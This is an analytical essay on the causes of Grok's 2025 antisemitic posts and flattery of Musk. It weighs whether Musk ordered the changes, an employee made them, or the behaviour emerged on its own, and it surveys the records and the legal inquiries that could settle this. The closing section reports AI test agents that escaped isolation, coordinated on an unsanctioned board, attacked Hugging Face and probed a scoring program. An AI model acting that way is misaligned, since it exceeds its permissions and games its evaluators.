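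The article doesn't mention the May edit. If one of its sources had known of an order from Musk, the reporters would presumably have printed it, since it would have been bigger news than anything else in the piece. But they were asking why people had left, and most of the departures they describe were from Tesla. They also found that fear of retribution keeps most former employees from criticizing Musk. So the lack of a named witness is weaker evidence in his favor than it would be if former staff spoke freely.

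### What Musk asked for in July

The public record supports the claim that Musk wanted Grok's answers to move to the right in July and that xAI changed its instructions to achieve this. He complained about Grok's answers, asked for "divisive facts" and announced an improved Grok on 4 July. xAI then published instructions that addressed his objections. NPR also connected the changes to answers that had frustrated him and his supporters. The evidence that Musk was driving the changes was already fairly strong by the morning of 8 July, although Quiroz-Gutierrez still thought it unclear. Musk's post of 12 July about working on the system prompt made the evidence stronger. He may not have seen the exact wording of the instructions before xAI uploaded them.

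Neither the press reports nor xAI's account contains evidence that Musk ordered antisemitic posts, and wanting a right-wing chatbot is different from wanting one that praises Hitler. Such an order is also unlikely because the posts appeared a day before xAI launched Grok 4, which 80,000 Hours calls the biggest launch in the company's short history. Grok also wrote sexually explicit posts about Linda Yaccarino, then the chief executive of X, which the site's owner would not plausibly have requested. 80,000 Hours concluded that nobody had intended any of this.

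The conclusion is probably right about the praise of Hitler, but "it just happened" understates people's responsibility. The revived instructions told Grok to be "maximally based", and according to Platformer, Musk had been advertising Grok as the most "based" chatbot. Whoever wrote those instructions was trying to build the character Musk was advertising. He may have approved them when they were first in use, even if their return in July was an accident.

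Grok's replies from the weekend before are harder to judge because the revived lines were not yet in place. thezvi asked how much of Grok's behavior was malice, meaning that xAI had deliberately steered it towards certain sources, and how much was stupidity, meaning that it trusted whatever it found. thezvi concluded that "From this alone, one cannot say", but thought everyone involved would rather Grok had not responded in these ways. An instruction to distrust the press could have contributed to the antisemitic answers even if whoever requested it had only wanted Grok to stop citing Rolling Stone.

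Some people have also found Musk's conduct afterwards suspicious. According to 80,000 Hours, he joined other users in mourning Microsoft's chatbot Tay and reacted with laughter to a poll. He evidently found some of the episode funny, but that doesn't show that he had planned it, and in the same days he was describing "mechahitler" as something he was trying to avoid. His reactions are better evidence of how seriously he took the damage.

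### The flattery of November 2025

In November 2025 Grok began to rank Musk above almost anyone users compared him with. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* collected examples in which Grok rated him a better role model than Jesus, better than Hitler at conquering Europe, and a better pitcher than the Hall of Fame player Randy Johnson. Grok also picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning for the 1998 NFL draft.

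404 Media wrote that xAI had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok. In *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*, Gizmodo attributed Grok's flattery of Musk to his repeated "fixes", which it thought were simply meant to make Grok agree with him. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", much as in July he had blamed manipulation by users.

His explanation is partly right. Nobody at xAI is likely to have asked for the claim in 404 Media's headline, and users must have supplied the more ridiculous contests. But it doesn't explain why Grok chose Musk when asked a plain question about LeBron James. That question gave Grok no user preference to go along with, so the preference for Musk was already in the model or its instructions.

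That preference could have come from an order to speak well of Musk, which could easily have gone too far, as the edit in May did. It could also have come from training. xAI admitted in July that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions to align itself with the company, and a model that identifies that closely with its maker might also overrate its maker's owner. xAI told Grok that month not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs, but that instruction wouldn't necessarily have stopped it from praising his pitching.

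Reporters could have tested Musk's explanation by asking Grok the same questions with another billionaire's name in place of his. If Grok had also ranked Jeff Bezos above Randy Johnson, the users' phrasing would explain much of the flattery. If it had done this only for Musk, the cause would have been something specific to him, though the test could not have shown whether anyone at xAI had introduced it on purpose.

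## Records that could identify the cause

Outsiders can learn how a change affected Grok's answers by questioning it, but they can't learn who wanted the change that way. Evidence of who wanted it would be in internal records at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. When an engineer at a software company changes a file, a version-control system automatically records the old and new text, the engineer's account name and the time. A review tool records which colleagues approved the change, and staff usually discuss it in chat or email. The servers that run a chatbot may also keep a copy of everything they send to the model, though companies often delete such copies after a while.

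### What each record would look like

The table applies to one change at a time. xAI made several in July, and Musk could have ordered one while another was an accident.

| Record | Owner instruction | Rogue edit | Emergent drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and approvals of the change | A senior person approves it or tells staff to skip review | One employee's account, with no approval from anyone in authority | An approved change with another purpose, or no change at that time |
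| Messages about the change | A request from Musk or someone acting for him, dated before the change | No request beforehand, and colleagues asking afterwards who did it | Requests about tone or media bias that don't mention what Grok went on to post |
| Full text sent to the model for a bad reply | An instruction on the subject of the reply | The same instruction | No such instruction, only hateful material from the thread or a search |
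| History of the code that revived the July lines | Someone restores the lines at a superior's request | Someone restores them without telling reviewers | An unrelated update brings them back |
| Model versions and training data | A model trained on material Musk requested goes live before the bad replies | An employee swaps the model or its training data without approval | A routine update, or the same model throughout |
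| Ablation data | The line about offending the politically correct causes most of the bad replies | The same result | The lines on tone and engagement cause most of them |
| Deleted posts | Replies change abruptly when the ordered change goes live | Replies change just as abruptly | Replies worsen gradually, mainly in threads that were already hostile |

The approvals and messages are the best evidence of whether Musk gave an order or an employee acted on their own idea. The text sent to the model, the ablation data and the deleted posts would look much the same in both cases, but they could still show whether anyone had told Grok to write about the subject.

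For the May posts, the most useful document would be the full text that the model received with the question about Gunnar Henderson. It would contain the wording that xAI left out of its statement, including any order to mention South Africa in every reply. It would also show whether the instruction was in a description of the user's post, as Colin Fraser guessed, and not in the system prompt. The full text that Grok received at 7:01 AM Pacific on Thursday 15 May, when it cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll, would show whether any of the edit was still in place.

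For July, investigators would want a copy from the weekend, when Grok was already blaming Jewish executives for the content of films. If it included the revived lines, xAI had misdated their return. If it didn't, investigators would next check the deployment log, which lists the version of the model running at each moment. They could also use the log to check Talia Ringer's suspicion that xAI had connected Grok 4 to the bot before the model's release.

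Old code restored by accident tends to leave a recognizable trace in the version history. For example, an engineer might copy the bot's code in April to work on a new feature, and a colleague might delete the eleven lines in May. If the engineer overwrites the current version with the April copy in July, the lines return among hundreds of unrelated changes. Someone restoring them on purpose would more likely have changed only the file that contained them. The history might also show who first wrote the lines and who approved them.

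A missing approval may mean less at xAI than at a larger company. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. With so few people to check for hateful output, engineers may routinely have made changes without safety approval.

### A worked example with invented numbers

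A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two explanations. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence if owner instruction) ÷ P(evidence if rogue edit)

The example below concerns the May edit and assumes that one of these two explanations is true. All its numbers are invented and are not estimates of what happened at xAI. It starts with a 50 percent chance of owner instruction.

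The company first reverses the edit and calls it unauthorized. If an employee had acted alone, the company would do this with a probability of, say, 0.90. If the owner had ordered the edit, the company would still want to end the embarrassment and would have a strong reason to blame someone else, so the probability is 0.80. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89, which lowers the chance of owner instruction from 50 to 47 percent.

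Investigators then obtain the approval log. It could turn out in three ways, each with its own ratio.

| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Probability if owner instruction | Probability if rogue edit | Likelihood ratio | Chance of owner instruction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reversal, with the edit called unauthorized | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 47% |
| Then a log in which a senior executive approves the edit | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 98% |
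| Or a log with no approval | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 20% |
| Or a log that is missing | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.7 | 60% |

For the executive's approval, the odds are 0.89 × 60, or about 53 to 1. The ratio of 60 is large because such an approval would be very unlikely (0.01) if an employee had acted alone. It would still be large if the 0.60 were much lower.

Someone who initially saw a 20 percent chance that Musk was responsible would be at 18 percent after the company's statement and 93 percent after seeing the executive's approval in the log. Someone who started at 80 percent would move to 78 and then above 99. The statement leaves the two people about 60 points apart, while the log brings them within about 7.

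xAI has said that the edit circumvented review, so if its statement is true, the log has no approval in it. That result favors a rogue edit, but not overwhelmingly. In the invented figures, the person who began at 80 percent would still be at 50, because an owner in a hurry may also have an edit made without review.

Version control records the account that made a change, but the account may not identify a person, because engineers sometimes share accounts or make changes through automated ones. Even a complete log might not show whether Musk requested the change, since he could have asked by telephone or in a meeting. Finding no message from him is therefore weaker evidence for a rogue edit than a message requesting the change would be against it.

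The person who made the edit could supply the missing information by testifying. But that person would have a reason to name Musk, to shift the blame, and a reason to protect him, to avoid retaliation. Former employees of his companies told the Financial Times that they feared retribution. The testimony would be stronger evidence if it included details investigators could check, such as the time of a call.

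### Questions from members of Congress

In a U.S. Senate letter dated 21 July 2025, lawmakers asked Musk five questions and set a deadline of 11 August. They asked what procedures xAI used to keep antisemitic material out of its training data and to test updates before release, and whether it planned any version of Grok for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". They also asked whether xAI had departed from its usual process in the two episodes, whether it had seen warning signs, and which of the checks it promised in May it had introduced.

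They did not ask who had made the May edit, who had requested it or what it said. Their questions about July concerned the update Musk announced on 4 July, although more than a week before they wrote, xAI had publicly blamed a code change made on 7 July. xAI could have answered all five questions truthfully without disclosing anything that would distinguish owner instruction from a rogue edit. An xAI representative had not responded to a request for comment when Axios published *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* (2025) the next day.

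Other members of Congress asked more directly about the cause. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm*, from Representative Gottheimer's office, reproduces a letter in which House members expressed concern about "the internal actions that led to this dark turn". Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, announced what appears to be the same letter and wrote that he was asking Musk to address "why this happened". Nebraska Examiner's *Bacon joins probe Musk and Grok AI over allegations antisemitism* reported that his office had not yet heard back from Musk or xAI.

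Some lawmakers wrote instead to the Department of Defense, which had just given xAI a contract. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) quotes their letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, which raised "Mr. Musk's potential direct influence" over the version of Grok sold to the government. Their evidence was that the posts came soon after his 4 July announcement, but that timing fits an order to sound less left-wing as well as an order to praise Hitler. A large customer can make access to a supplier's change records a condition of buying, so the Pentagon was in some ways better placed than Congress to get them. In February 2026 senators wrote a letter objecting to a federal agency's possible use of Grok, and a summary from Senator Schiff's office (2026) cites the Holocaust reply as one reason.

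Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer. That takes a subpoena, normally from a committee. Axios pointed out that the federal government had not yet addressed the ethics of steering an AI in a chosen direction, so proof that Musk had ordered a political change would not by itself have shown that he had broken a rule.

### The European Commission's inquiry

European regulators have more power to obtain records. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can demand information, interview people and carry out inspections, as the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) explains. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic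 comments* (2025).

Poland acted first, when its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission on 9 July 2025 "to open an investigation into an alleged breach of the DSA", according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The Commission confirmed that it was in touch with X and national authorities. The following Monday, it called in xAI representatives for a technical meeting the next day, according to Kolodny's *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*.

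On 19 September the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts of mid-2025. It disclosed the request the following January in a release reprinted by IT-Online. The request had more force than the senators' letter because the Commission can fine companies for false answers. But the Commission published neither its questions nor X's answers, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked for the text sent to the model or only for a description of X's safeguards.

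Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier later recalled a request that followed posts undermining recognition of the Holocaust, according to The Record. He may have meant the September request, or another that followed Grok's November posts about Auschwitz.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, after users got Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, including children. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into the risks of deploying Grok on X in the EU, including the spread of illegal content. This could cover the 2025 posts, since Holocaust denial is illegal in several member states, but the release's examples are sexual images. Gawkowski wrote that the Commission had acted at Poland's request, according to PAP's *Global big techs not exempt EU digital laws says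 Polish minister*. He may have meant Poland's July 2025 request, which was about a different scandal from the one that prompted the investigation.

The investigation could still turn up a risk assessment of Grok from early 2025, which might show whether anyone at X had foreseen that the bot would copy users' hatred. The Commission is examining whether X wrote such an assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform, as the DSA can require. But Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found no mention of Grok in X's three annual risk reports, so X may never have written one. The investigation was still open when she published her findings on 3 December 2026.

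The Commission's only fine on X in these proceedings, €120 million in December 2025, was for other matters, which SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) lists as deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising, and insufficient data access for researchers. Data access is somewhat relevant to the Grok episodes, since researchers with better access could have saved more of the July posts before xAI deleted them.

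The Commission can also decide the case without finding out who inside the company was responsible, because the DSA requires X to assess and reduce its risks whether Musk ordered a change, an employee made it secretly or nobody intended the result.

### The French criminal case

Paris prosecutors have more reason to investigate intent. Their cybercrime unit opened a case in January 2025 after a French lawmaker alleged that X had biased its algorithms. In July they requested access to X's recommendation engine and to data on users' posts, and Musk has been defiant since, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026).

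Grok became part of the case in November 2025, after it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Prosecutors said "the functioning of the AI will be examined", according to The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*. They were referring to the November posts, not the Holocaust reply in May or the praise of Hitler in July, but an examination of how Grok worked could still turn up records of the earlier changes.

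Berry (2026) reports in *France* that French police searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency, on 3 February 2026. The records that could explain Grok's posts are more likely to be with its engineers in the United States. Musk welcomed a report that American justice officials had refused to help the French investigators, according to CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026).

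Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X, did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May investigating judges took over the case, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, xAI and two related companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The alleged offenses include complicity in denying crimes against humanity, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*, and organized manipulation of a data processing system. To prove the manipulation, prosecutors would need evidence of who gave instructions.

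In March the prosecutors told the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission that the controversy over Grok's sexual deepfakes "may have been deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI. That is a theory of owner instruction, but it concerns a later scandal, and the financial motive would hardly fit the 2025 posts.

### Lawsuits and securities filings

SpaceX had to describe its legal risks when it listed on the stock market in 2026. In a draft prospectus, it disclosed that authorities in various countries had opened inquiries concerning social media or AI, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). In the public version, it warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* connected these warnings with the July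 posts, but the connection was the reporter's own.

The general passage on litigation in SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, names no individual case and refers readers to a separate section on legal proceedings. In August the company disclosed that it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists disputes over content moderation, privacy, patents and sexual deepfakes, so the sum can't be used to estimate what the 2025 posts might cost.

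A company has to warn investors about risks in its prospectus, but it has little reason to explain an old mistake there. If SpaceX described the cause of the July posts in a filing, that account would deserve more weight than xAI's posts on X, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors.

Civil lawsuits could reveal more, since each side in an American court can demand the other's internal documents. Vergnolle cites a complaint over Grok's sexual images which alleges that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". Plaintiffs in such a case might obtain records of how xAI reviewed changes to Grok in 2025, though they would have less reason to ask about a sentence on South Africa.

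### How outsiders examined the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood, published theirs the same day, Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

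METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal its answers.

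METR needed detailed records of what the agents had written to make those counts. The equivalent for Grok would be the full text behind each bad reply, which would let outsiders check xAI's ablations and the date of the July update. xAI investigated both Grok episodes itself and published only its conclusions and the eleven revived lines.

The agents' messages were also evidence of their purpose, because the agents had planned the attack in writing. Grok's prompts would not be evidence of purpose in the same way, because people wanted the changes and may have discussed them elsewhere. An outside review of Grok would therefore need staff messages and interviews as well as the model's logs. A company is likely to be more reluctant to provide the messages and interviews than the logs, particularly when they may concern its owner.
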